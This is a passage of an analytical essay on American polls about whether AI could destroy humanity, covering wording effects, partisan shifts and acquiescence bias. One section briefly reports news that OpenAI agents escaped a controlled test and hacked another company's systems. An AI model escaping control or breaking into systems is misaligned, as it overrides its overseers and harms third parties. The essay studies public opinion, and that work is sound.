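| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | How big is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, small 15%, none 7% | 15% |
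| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% | 2% |

### Will AI threaten humanity or help it?

Quinnipiac's first question asked people to choose whether AI would threaten humanity or help it. According to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*, 54% said it would threaten humanity and 31% said it would help. People who expected both great benefits and serious dangers had to pick one or decline to answer.

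Four months earlier, 46% of respondents to a similar Monmouth question had chosen the middle answer, "about equal". Quinnipiac's poll offered no middle answer, and its pessimistic share was 13 points larger than Monmouth's, while its optimistic share was 22 points larger. The comparison is rough because the questions also differ in other ways, but it suggests that a fair number of the 54% would have said "about equal" if they could.

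Tim Malloy, a polling analyst at Quinnipiac, said that Americans, except for the youngest, clearly saw AI as "a vehicle of destruction" rather than "a force for good". That fits Monmouth's finding that people under 35 worried least.

In the spring of 2023, only 24% of employed respondents were concerned that AI might replace them in their jobs, and 77% were not. People evidently found it easier to believe that AI endangered humanity than that it endangered their own jobs, at least at a time when few had seen a colleague lose work to a chatbot.

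### Did half the country expect AI to destroy humanity?

Between 23 and 27 October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future". One prediction was "AI will destroy humanity", which 53% thought likely. This was the bluntest of the four questions because it said "will" rather than "could" or "may". The margin of error was 3.1 points (YouGov, 2025), so the true figure could be about half.

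The answers to the other four predictions make this result look like weaker evidence of fear than it does on its own. Alone, it looks much stronger than the 61% from Reuters/Ipsos, because the statement is a forecast.

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely | Total unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% | 39% |
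| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% | 36% |
| AI will help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% | 40% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 38% | 63% | 37% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% | 47% |

A majority thought each of these likely. Since 61% and 63% add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have said both that AI would probably never surpass human intelligence and that it would probably become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Both predictions could be true, because a machine could be hard to control through speed or numbers, but few people can have had that in mind. Many respondents probably used "somewhat likely" to mean "I can imagine it". If so, the 34% who gave that answer about the destruction of humanity weren't forecasting it, and the 20% who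 said "very likely" are a better measure of how many people expected it.

The previous question in the survey asked what effect AI would have on humanity as a whole, and 47% said mostly negative, 29% equally positive and negative, and 10% mostly positive. At least 6% of respondents therefore thought AI would probably destroy humanity but did not say its effect would be mostly negative, which is hard to make sense of.

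Part of the explanation is probably that people could answer "not sure" about AI's overall effect, and 13% did, but they couldn't for the five predictions. Excluding those who weren't sure, 54% expected a mostly negative effect, almost the same as the 53% who thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. Many people may therefore have answered the question about destroying humanity as if it were about whether AI is good or bad.

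YouGov also asked for the prediction at the end of 23 questions about AI, in a survey that covered the government shutdown, the World Series and Halloween candy. Shortly before it, YouGov had asked whether various uses of chatbots were acceptable, and 83% said that having a romantic relationship with one was not. Being asked about this may have made some people gloomier about AI before they judged its long-term future. But YouGov had also asked people who had used a chatbot whether they had found it helpful, and 85% said they had.

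As in Quinnipiac's poll, people were less pessimistic about themselves. Only 32% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on their own lives, compared with 47% for humanity.

### What happened in September 2026?

Before the next two polls, AI companies and their employees had given the public new reasons to worry. OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's systems. Neither company knew at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

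Early in September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, because he thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), published on the technology site Futurism, reported that he accused the company of "gambling with our lives". He also claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of such a catastrophe within the next decade at more than 10%.

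Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a long essay asking America's leading AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea. The *New York Times* covered the essay on 12 September, and Public First started interviewing for Politico the next day.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of respondents said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. President Trump, by contrast, dismissed the warnings about existential risk.

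### How did Politico measure the risk?

Politico asked people to rate the risk on a scale from none to "almost certain", instead of asking whether they agreed or were worried. This is better than asking whether they agree that something "may" happen, because people who think the danger is real but remote can say so.

The news reports focused mostly on the upper end of the scale. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a Chinese-language story from the Russian state news agency, gives figures for the lower end, where 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none. Landymore gives the same total, 22%, for "very small" or no risk. The remaining 15% gave no answer on the scale.

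With the whole distribution, the result can support several different totals:

| People counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Almost certain or significant risk | 37% |
| At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Any risk at all | 78% |
| Moderate risk, small risk or none | 48% |

Politico's 63% includes the 26% who chose "moderate", the middle of five answers. People who haven't thought much about a subject often choose the middle answer, so some of the 26% may have meant that there is some risk and they don't know how much. Without the 26%, the share who saw a large risk falls to a little over a third.

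The 17% who chose "almost certain" went further than the people whose warnings were in the news. Hubinger's estimate, which was reported around the world, was a chance somewhat above 10%, so he would presumably have picked "significant". Some of the 17% may have meant that AI would almost certainly have the *ability* to destroy humanity, and others may have been expressing how strongly they felt. Still, 17% is close to the 20% who told YouGov a year earlier that the destruction of humanity was very likely. The questions were too different to show whether the group was growing, but together the two results suggest that about a fifth of Americans will choose the most pessimistic answer available.

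Politico also asked about AI leaders' warnings that the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents thought the leaders believe what they say, while 26% thought they were marketing their products by making them seem more powerful, according to The Express Tribune. About a quarter chose neither view. Respondents who saw the warnings as marketing could still think AI is dangerous.

### Why was Quinnipiac's figure higher?

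Two weeks after Politico published its poll, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is ten points higher than Politico's 63%, although both pollsters asked about roughly the same danger in the same month.

Opinion may have shifted a little between the polls, but the difference in questions is a better explanation. Quinnipiac asked about concern, and people who told Politico the risk was small could reasonably have told Quinnipiac they were somewhat concerned, because even a small risk of losing everything is concerning. The claim is also easy to accept because it is about "future" systems and is qualified by "could" and "potentially." Only 2% gave Quinnipiac no answer, compared with 15% in Politico's poll, which made a concerned majority easier to reach.

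The 38% who were very concerned in Quinnipiac's poll are more notable, because only 25% were very worried in Monmouth's 2023 poll, which had the most similar question. Both questions are about the survival of the human species, use hedged wording, and offer four levels of worry or concern.

| Level of worry or concern | Monmouth, January 2023 | Quinnipiac, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very | 25% | 38% |
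| Somewhat | 30% | 35% |
| Not too / not so | 28% | 14% |
| Not at all | 16% | 11% |

Of the comparisons between 2023 and 2026, this one deserves the most weight, and it shows an 18-point rise in the total. But "concerned" is a milder word than "worried", so some people who would have told Monmouth they were not too worried might have told Quinnipiac they were somewhat concerned. Monmouth also mentioned machines with AI that "could eventually" be a threat, whereas Quinnipiac asked when rogue agents were in the news. I expect part of the rise is real, but we can't work out how much from these two polls.

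### Why don't these polls show a trend?

Quinnipiac University found in May 2023 that 54% of respondents thought AI would threaten humanity, and in September 2026 that 73% were concerned about human survival. These results don't show that fear rose by 19 points, because expecting a threat is different from being concerned about survival.

The September 2026 poll also asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. 53% said more harm and 34% said more good, almost the same as in 2023 (54% and 31%). Someone comparing only these answers would conclude that opinion had not changed in more than three years.

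Neither conclusion is sound. The 2023 question was about humanity, while the harm question is about daily life. On the survival question, respondents rate their level of concern instead of choosing between two sides. Within one poll, conducted in a single week, results for the harm and survival questions were 20 points apart. Changing the question can therefore produce a gap as large as the supposed rise, even if no one changes their mind.

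The four polls and the Reuters/Ipsos one also measure different things. Agreeing with Ipsos's statement means accepting that a disaster is possible. Quinnipiac's 2023 question is about whether AI will turn out well or badly, Yahoo's is about how likely it is to destroy humanity, Politico's is about how large the risk is, and Quinnipiac's latest is about how concerned people feel. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might agree with Ipsos's statement, tell Quinnipiac in 2023 that AI would help humanity, tell Yahoo that humanity's destruction was not very likely, tell Politico that the risk was moderate, and tell Quinnipiac in 2026 that they were somewhat concerned. That one opinion would put them in three of the five majorities.

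Differences in method matter less. By July 2026, Quinnipiac was weighting its samples to party identification and the result of the 2024 presidential election, as well as census figures (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). It can't have used the 2024 result in 2023. In Politico's poll, Harris and Trump voters differed by ten points on the risk to humanity, so if the new weights moved 5% of the sample from one group to the other, the total would change by only half a point. YouGov (2026) also weights by the 2024 vote, so the same reasoning applies.

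Pollsters repeat few questions word for word. Our World in Data's *Data update* criticizes most surveys on AI as snapshots and lists two recurring YouGov surveys among the few sources for long-run trends. One covers workers' fear of automation and the other covers whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, so neither is about the fate of humanity.

YouGov does have an occasional series on that subject, which began with its April 2023 question about the end of the human race.

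| Date | Adults interviewed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| Published September 2026 | – | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

(The YouGov results for November 2023 are five figures, 18%, 25%, 24%, 23% and 11%, and the 43% assumes that they run in the usual order from very concerned to not sure.)

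Concern fell by ten points in about 20 months, while AI became much more capable and far more people started using it. That drop is much too large to be chance. MarketingProfs, a marketing site that reported the 2024 result, adds that 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, so the drop can't simply mean that familiarity with AI reassures everyone.

By 2026 concern had risen again. If moderates' level of concern was between that of liberals and conservatives, the national figure was between 44% and 61%, at least eight points higher than in 2024. The four media polls do not show the earlier dip because none of them was taken during it.

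### Did Democrats and Republicans trade places?

Comparing groups within a poll is safer than comparing totals between polls, because everyone in a poll answers the same question. In September 2026, 70% of Kamala Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023 found a gap of the same size in the opposite direction, with figures of 70% for Trump's 2020 voters and 60% for Joe Biden's.

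The gap in Politico's poll is probably not due to chance. If the sample included about 700 voters for each candidate, which is a guess based on turnout, the margin of error for the difference would be around five points.

The partisan reversal is probably real, because three polls point the same way. The wording could have produced it, since Ipsos's statement was about "uncontrollable effects", which may have appealed to people who distrust large institutions, many of whom were Republicans. But YouGov asked liberals and conservatives the same question in both years, and liberals went from three points less concerned than conservatives to 17 points more. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious between 18 and 21 September.

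The change seems to have come from the left becoming more afraid, because the figure for conservatives in YouGov's series hardly changed. One plausible reason is that President Trump had made AI an economic priority and played down its dangers, so worrying about AI became a way of disagreeing with him. Opposition to technology companies may have had a similar effect. Neither poll tested these explanations.

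Landymore reports that the 17% who thought the destruction of humanity almost certain were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters, so the ten-point gap must come mainly from people who chose "significant" or "moderate". Partisanship may influence how people with milder views describe them, while those who are nearly certain of catastrophe may have reached that view for other reasons.

### Is it a lasting change or a reaction to the news?

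Pollsters tend to ask about AI destroying humanity when it is in the news, so they may often measure fear when it is near its peak. Ipsos interviewed people in May 2023, about a week after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. YouGov ran its April 2023 poll soon after Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Politico began its interviews the day after the *New York Times* reported on Amodei's essay. YouGov recorded its lowest figure in late 2024, when there was no comparable scare.

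This is a reason to expect some of the fear in September 2026 to fade. But there is also good evidence that Americans were turning against AI well before that month:

- Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from the previous April.
- Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.
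- Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports the same direction among the young from interviews in late June.

The change among young people is notable because they had been the exception in Quinnipiac's 2023 poll and the least worried group in Monmouth's.

The fortnight of warnings in September, which most Americans had followed, seems to have added little to this general dislike. Quinnipiac's harm figure went from 55% in March to 53% in September, when its release described "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question began in March. But the September poll had a margin of error of three points. If August's was similar, the margin for the change is about 4.2 points, so the rise could be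 chance.

However, these questions are about society and daily life rather than extinction, the subject of the warnings. In Monmouth's two polls, worry about the human race rose while expected harm to society stayed flat. So fear for humanity may have jumped in September 2026 even though general attitudes didn't.

To tell how the news affected fear of AI, a pollster would need to ask the same question at least three times: before the news, during it and several months later. If fear rose and then fell back, the rise was mostly a reaction to the news. If fear rose and stayed up, the news had a lasting effect, but if it had already been rising at the same rate, the news may not have mattered much.

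It would help to interview the same people each time. A panel makes this possible, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center has already put its core questions about AI to its random panel twice, in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. For two readings of *n* people each, with opinion near 50%, the margin of error for a change is about 98 × √(2(1 − *r*)/*n*) points, where *r* is the correlation between a person's first and second answers. With separate samples *r* is zero, and 1,200 people each time would give a margin of 4.0 points. If the same people answer and *r* is 0.7, it falls to 2.2. (Weighting would increase both figures.)

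A panel can also show who changed their minds. If the total stayed at 50%, a tenth of the country might still have become frightened while another tenth calmed down, and separate samples would not show this. The main drawback is that people who know they will be asked about AI again may start paying more attention to it. Annenberg's second round ended on 19 July, so it could serve as a baseline for September's events if the centre asks the same people again.

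The first polls after September give only indirect evidence of whether Americans see AI as a threat to humanity. On 8 October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. Discontent with the pace of AI had outlasted the first weeks of headlines, but people can think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs, schools or electricity bills, without expecting it to end humanity.

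## What do people mean when they say AI threatens humanity?

Someone who says AI threatens humanity may expect it to kill everyone, or may think there is a small chance it will. Others mean a collapse of civilisation that many people would survive, or the harm that criminals and governments could do with AI. Some are thinking about jobs, or about people losing the qualities that make them human, and some simply dislike the technology. Pollsters have asked about most of these separately, so we have a rough idea of how common each is.

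Only a minority of Americans expect AI to cause human extinction. In the poll that Jain reported in mid-2026, 27% of registered voters thought extinction likely, while 73% of adults told Quinnipiac in September that they were concerned about human survival. If the two samples represent roughly the same public, at least 46% of Americans were concerned without thinking extinction likely. The alarming news between the two polls may have increased the share who thought it likely, but that share would have had to rise by about ten points to make up even half of the concerned group.

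A 2018 survey by the research group GovAI, listed by AI Impacts, also suggests that few people expect the worst. GovAI asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person. Twelve percent of respondents predicted an "extremely bad" outcome, a category that included human extinction, and another 22% predicted an outcome that was bad on balance.

Civilisation could collapse without everyone dying, but only 28% of people saw a real risk that AI could lead to a breakdown in human civilisation. That was the lowest share for any of the seven dangers Public First asked about in March 2023. In the same survey, 56% were worried about AI, so at least half of the worried people either had something else in mind or were worried about a breakdown they didn't consider a real risk.

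"Catastrophe" is an even vaguer word. The AI Policy Institute asked voters in July 2023 how likely AI was to accidentally cause a catastrophic event, and 53% said it was extremely or very likely. Only 43% were extremely or very concerned about a threat to the existence of the human race. The gap may partly reflect the difference between asking about likelihood and asking about concern, but some respondents were probably imagining a catastrophe on the scale of a power cut or a plane crash.

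Saying that AI threatens humanity can also mean that it is dangerous without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, reports that half of Americans think advanced AI is very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. Someone who holds that view but expects good safeguards could be fairly relaxed about the future.

### Jobs and human qualities

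People find it much easier to believe that AI will eliminate jobs. In the Public First survey, respondents rated rising unemployment as the most important of seven risks from advanced AI. In May 2026, 78% of Americans said that AI companies and developers were trying to replace human workers with AI, according to CBS News (2026). Balara reported that in a Fox News poll a month earlier, 56% of voters said AI hurt job creation and 21% said it helped, while 63% said it hurt privacy and 13% said it helped. Someone who expects nearly everybody to lose both their job and their privacy might well call that a threat to humanity, even though neither loss threatens the species.

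The word "humanity" makes this more likely, because it can mean either the human species or the quality of being human, and many Americans expect AI to damage the second. Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035* reports that the public expected AI to have a more negative than positive effect on all 12 human capacities in its survey, including social and emotional intelligence.

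Someone with these worries could honestly have told Quinnipiac in 2023 that AI would "threaten humanity". That answer would make less sense for Monmouth's question about "the existence of the human race" or Quinnipiac's 2026 question about "human survival". The survival question produced the highest figure, so the double meaning of "humanity" can't be the main reason majorities sound afraid.

### How would someone who puts the risk at 2% answer?

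Suppose a woman thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century. She also expects AI to help medicine and hurt her local newspaper. Four pollsters ask her about AI.

She has to agree with the Reuters/Ipsos statement that AI's uncontrollable effects "may risk" the future of humankind, because a 2% chance of extinction is a risk. She could even agree strongly, since she is quite sure the chance isn't zero.

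Monmouth asked people how worried they were, and a person's estimate of the risk doesn't determine her answer. A respondent who sees a two per cent chance that AI will kill everyone could honestly say "very worried", since two per cent of eight billion people is 160 million expected deaths. She could also honestly say "not too worried" if she thinks that things will probably be fine and that she can't do much about it anyway.

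On Politico's scale, she could call a 2% chance a "significant" risk, though "small" seems the obvious choice. People often use "risk" to cover how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. If one flight in 50 crashed, nobody would say that flying carried a small risk.

Quinnipiac's 2026 question is about concern, so her answer depends mostly on her temperament, as it does with Monmouth's. The table shows what she might say as a calm person and as an anxious one.

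| Poll | Calm | Anxious | Headline figure she could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2023 | Agree | Agree | 61% |
| Monmouth, 2023 | Not too worried | Very worried | 55% |
| Politico, 2026 | Small risk | Significant risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | Not so concerned | Very concerned | 73% |

With the same belief about AI, she counts toward one of the four headline figures if she is calm and all four if she is anxious. If she is somewhere in between, she would probably say she was somewhat worried, call the risk small and say she was somewhat concerned, which counts her in three. A neighbour who puts the chance of extinction at 60% would most likely count toward all four, so the totals can't distinguish him from an anxious person who puts it at 2%. Jain's question could distinguish them, because the anxious person would have to say that extinction was unlikely.

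It's hard to say whether her estimate of 2% is high or low by American standards, because it is above the median answer in Public First's survey (1%) but far below the median in Rethink Priorities' survey three months later (15%). Low estimates didn't necessarily reflect optimism, either. Among Public First's respondents who put the chance below 1%, the most common reason, given by 53%, was that something else, such as climate change or nuclear war, was more likely to destroy civilisation.

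### Are people more afraid of AI or of the people using it?

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll followed its question on survival by asking which concerned respondents more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Fifty-two percent chose humans using AI and 33% chose autonomous agents. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

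This question is a forced choice, meaning people had to pick one of the answers offered even if they would rather have picked both or neither. It shows which danger people put first if they have a preference. The 19-point gap is too large to be chance in a national poll of ordinary size, so more Americans evidently put human misuse first.

Asking people whether misuse of AI or autonomous agents concerns them more doesn't show how concerned they are. Someone who is very worried about both and finds misuse slightly worse gives the same answer as someone who has never thought about autonomous agents. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. But the result only shows that more people chose misuse, and each of them may have been just a little more worried about it.

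In the same poll, 25% of respondents were not so concerned or not concerned at all about human survival, yet 85% picked one of the question's two dangers to humanity, so at least a tenth of the sample must have done both. These people presumably took "harm to humanity" to mean something less than the end of humanity, or they picked an answer because the interviewer wanted one.

The 33% in the Quinnipiac poll is also not the share of Americans who fear AI acting on its own. In the CBS News poll from the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Harm to "people" is easier to imagine than harm to "humanity", which may explain part of the difference. But the most likely reason is that Quinnipiac's respondents could worry about autonomous agents and still choose misuse.

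People who worry most about misuse can also fear extinction. At least a quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about human survival and also more concerned about humans misusing AI than about autonomous agents. Some may have been thinking of a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, or a government that gives AI control of weapons. If either killed everyone, it would count as extinction from AI under most definitions.

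Others were probably thinking of more ordinary wrongdoing. Of seven possible risks in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 survey, voters were most concerned about someone using AI to hack their personal data, at 81%. Respondents may also distrust the people who build AI. In CBS News's May 2026 poll, 78% said that AI companies and developers were trying to give themselves more power, though 71% also said they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. And 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people might therefore see an AI company that puts millions out of work as an example of humans using AI to harm humanity.

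### What do people say in their own words?

Open-ended questions, which let people answer in their own words, avoid some of these problems because the pollster doesn't supply the danger. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters for their reactions to AI in May 2023, the same month as the Reuters/Ipsos poll. The common answers, as AI Impacts lists them, fell into three groups:

- 16% said they were afraid or scared, or that AI was dangerous.
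- 11% disliked it, called it a bad idea or said something else generally negative.
- 8% expressed concern, hesitancy, distrust or caution.

Together, these groups make up at most 35%, and less if anyone appears in more than one. In the same poll, 56% said they were extremely or very concerned about AI when Fox News offered them those words. People therefore express concern much more often when a pollster asks about it than when they have to bring it up themselves.

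None of the three groups is specifically about the end of humanity, but that is only weak evidence that no respondents had it in mind. Someone who says "dangerous" to a telephone interviewer may be picturing a robot uprising or a car that fails to brake, and the answer goes into the same group either way. People asked for a reaction also tend to name a feeling without explaining it.

Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) covers more than 10,000 Americans polled between April and August 2025, two-thirds of whom did not trust AI to be safe. Their main reasons, in their own words, were that it produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can use it maliciously and that it isn't under enough control and regulation. Inaccurate information is a much less severe concern than extinction. Insufficient control could include losing control of a superhuman machine, but it could equally mean that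 Congress hasn't passed a law regulating AI.

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) gives reason to think that the public has more than one kind of danger in mind. Its participants raised a wide range of risks across different uses of AI, although earlier research had suggested that many people knew of only a few.

People who say they worry about AI may have a specific harm in mind, such as losing their jobs. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll of autumn 2026, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. The Associated Press story on the poll quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was losing jobs, including his own. He could "just see a train of self-driving trucks" going up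 and down the interstate. Reporters choose whom to quote, so Theusch may not be typical, but a poll could easily count his worry as general concern about AI.

Neither Fox News nor Civiqs asked people to describe the catastrophe they imagined. Their results are good evidence of what comes to mind when Americans think about AI, which is mostly not the end of the world, but weaker evidence of what people mean when a pollster raises that possibility first.

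### Do the answers express a judgement or a mood?

One way to read the polls is to take the answers more or less literally. On this view, most Americans have really judged, though vaguely, that human survival is among the things at stake. They can't give a probability or explain how it would happen, but the same is true of most people who worry about nuclear war, and we still accept that nuclear war is what worries them.

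Quinnipiac's September poll gives some support to this literal reading, because concern about human survival evidently extended well beyond the people who expected AI to make their own lives worse. In the poll, 73% were concerned about survival, while 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Even if everyone in that 53% was concerned, the other 20 points must have come from the 47% who expected more good than harm or had no opinion, so at least about 43% of that group was concerned too.

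Monmouth's results also fit, because worry about the human race rose but expected harm did not, and a growing dislike of AI should have raised both. The Future of Life Institute found that people who knew more about AI were even more likely than others to see its risks as a good reason not to develop expert-level or superhuman systems. This would be expected if concern came partly from thinking about the subject, but the institute campaigns on the issue, and knowledgeable people may have heard more from campaigners.

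The other way to read the polls is that people feel uneasy about AI and express this in whatever words the pollster gives them. They agree that AI threatens jobs or humankind, depending on which one the statement mentions. On this reading, their unease is real, but the focus on extinction comes from the pollster's wording.

Unease about AI is common enough to produce large totals. When YouGov (2026) let people choose from a list of feelings about advances in AI that spring, 54% picked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". These are mild words for describing a threat of human extinction. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI, including 48% of those who used it every day. Evidently people can find AI useful and still feel uneasy about it. This weakens the argument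 from Quinnipiac's figures, because the 47% who didn't expect net harm in their daily lives may have been uneasy too.

The strange combinations of answers in the Yahoo News poll also favour this reading, as do Public First's finding that twice as many people worried about AI as saw a real risk to civilisation and most of the open-ended evidence. Overall, unease seems the better explanation for the high totals. It doesn't explain as well why worry about the human race can grow when expected harm doesn't, so the answers probably also reflect some real judgement about survival. The mix must vary from person to person, and the most obvious place to look for people who meant their answers literally is among the 27% who called extinction likely.

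Pollsters could find out much more at little expense. The simplest method would be to follow up as soon as people say they are concerned about human survival and ask what they were picturing. If most described extinction or the collapse of civilisation, the literal reading would look much stronger. If they mostly described unemployment, fake videos and cheating students, it would be hard to defend. Interviewers would have to avoid suggesting examples, and some people would make up a scenario because they felt they ought to have one.

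A pollster could test whether people respond to the size of the disaster by asking a random half of a sample how likely AI is to kill a million people, and the other half how likely it is to kill everyone. Anyone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone should also think it is likely to kill a million people, but many people should think only the smaller disaster is likely. With 1,000 people in each half, a difference of more than about 4.4 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance, before adjusting for weighting. If the two halves gave nearly the same answers, respondents would seem to be reacting to AI and danger in general.

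Pollsters may already have some of the evidence. Quinnipiac could publish how many of the 34% who expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives were concerned about human survival. If almost none were, that would suggest the survival question mostly measures dislike of AI. A figure of 60% would mean that many people who expect to benefit from AI still think it could be very dangerous.

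Pollsters could also test whether people change their answers after hearing arguments about extinction itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard science book talk on 11 March 2026, who were asked before and after the event how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. If arguments about how AI could kill everyone changed people's estimates of extinction but not their general opinion of AI, the two would have to be at least partly separate. People who go to a book talk at Harvard aren't typical of the country, so a pollster would need to try this with a random sample.

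## How much do the wording and the answer options raise the numbers?

A question's wording and answer options can shift poll results by ten percentage points or more, a large effect when the headline figures range from 53% to 73%. Most features of the AI questions probably raised the share of people who called AI a threat, but a few may have lowered it. Experiments on other subjects give a rough idea of the size of these effects.

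Pollsters usually measure the effect of wording with a split-ballot experiment, in which they divide a sample at random and give each half a different version of a question. The halves should be nearly identical, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of people favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties.

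### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, is mainly a problem for the Reuters/Ipsos figure of 61%, because Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with a statement. Monmouth, Quinnipiac and Politico instead asked about worry, concern or the size of the risk.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who studied this habit, reported in 1981 that wording affected the most educated people least. In December 2020, Seth Hill and Molly Roberts asked people whether various claims about the 2016 presidential election were true. Some people saw a claim, such as that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and others saw its opposite, that he had not. If nobody had a habit of answering "true", about the same share would have sided with the claim whichever version they saw.

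*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reanalyses that experiment and repeats it with two online panels in August 2025. The table gives averages over all the claims.

| Sample | Sided with the claim when shown its opposite | Sided with the claim when shown the claim | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid, December 2020 | 45% | 59% | 15 |
| Lucid, August 2025 | 44% | 56% | 12 |
| Bovitz–Forthright, August 2025 | 47% | 52% | 5 |

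If people are as likely to agree carelessly with a claim as with its opposite, the true figure is halfway between the two columns, and the positive wording adds half the gap, or 2.5 to 7.5 points. Subtracting this from the 61% leaves about 54% to 59%. The comparison is loose, because those experiments were about past events and Ipsos asked about the future. But many people were guessing in both cases, and people are probably most likely to agree with a pollster's statement when they are guessing.

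Pew says acquiescence is stronger when an interviewer is present, so Ipsos's online poll should be less affected. However, Ipsos used volunteers, and the gap in the experiments was much bigger on Lucid than on the better panel. The reanalysis attributes much of Lucid's problem to inattentive and dishonest respondents.

Pew recommends asking people to choose between two opposing statements rather than agree or disagree with one. In research on conspiracy theories, agree-disagree questions have sometimes produced more than three times as many believers as questions that also offered an alternative explanation and an "equally likely" option. The effect on the AI figure can't be nearly that large, since a figure of 61% leaves less room for inflation than a rare belief does. A Quinnipiac question from the same month provides a rough check. It asked whether AI would threaten humanity or help it,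 and 54% chose the threat, seven points below the Reuters/Ipsos figure. Some of that gap presumably comes from the difference between "will threaten" and "may risk".

Acquiescence matters less in comparisons between groups. According to *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, agree-disagree questions can inflate the share of people who endorse a statement, but it is less clear whether they distort how an attitude relates to other things. The eight-point gap between Republicans and Democrats in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could therefore be about right even if both parties' figures are too high. The gap would be wrong if one party had more people who tend to agree with any statement.

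### Questions that came earlier

Question order has produced effects of similar size. In December 2008, Pew asked people whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. When the question came right after one about George W. Bush's performance as president, 88% were dissatisfied, compared with 78% when it didn't. The same two questions had produced a six-point gap four years earlier.

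An earlier question can make people's answers more consistent. In November 2008, 66% of people said Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama on important issues, but 81% said so when they had just been asked whether Democratic leaders should work with Republicans. Apparently, people who had asked for cooperation from one side felt they should ask it of the other. Pew presumably picked clear examples for its guide, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

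Among the AI polls, question order could have most affected Monmouth's and the one for Yahoo News, because they asked about humanity after many other questions on AI. The earlier questions probably raised the numbers, but they could also have lowered them. Pew notes that after answering a specific question, people tend to leave that subject out of their answer to a later, more general one. Someone who had already complained to Monmouth about jobs and cheating might have thought only about survival when asked about humanity, which would have lowered the 55%.

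The order of the answers also matters a little. People on the telephone more often choose options they hear late in a list, while people reading a questionnaire more often choose those near the top. Monmouth's interviewers read the options from "very" worried down to "not at all", which probably lowered the share of people who said they were worried by a point or two. An online scale that starts with the strongest answer would raise that share.

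### No way to say "don't know"

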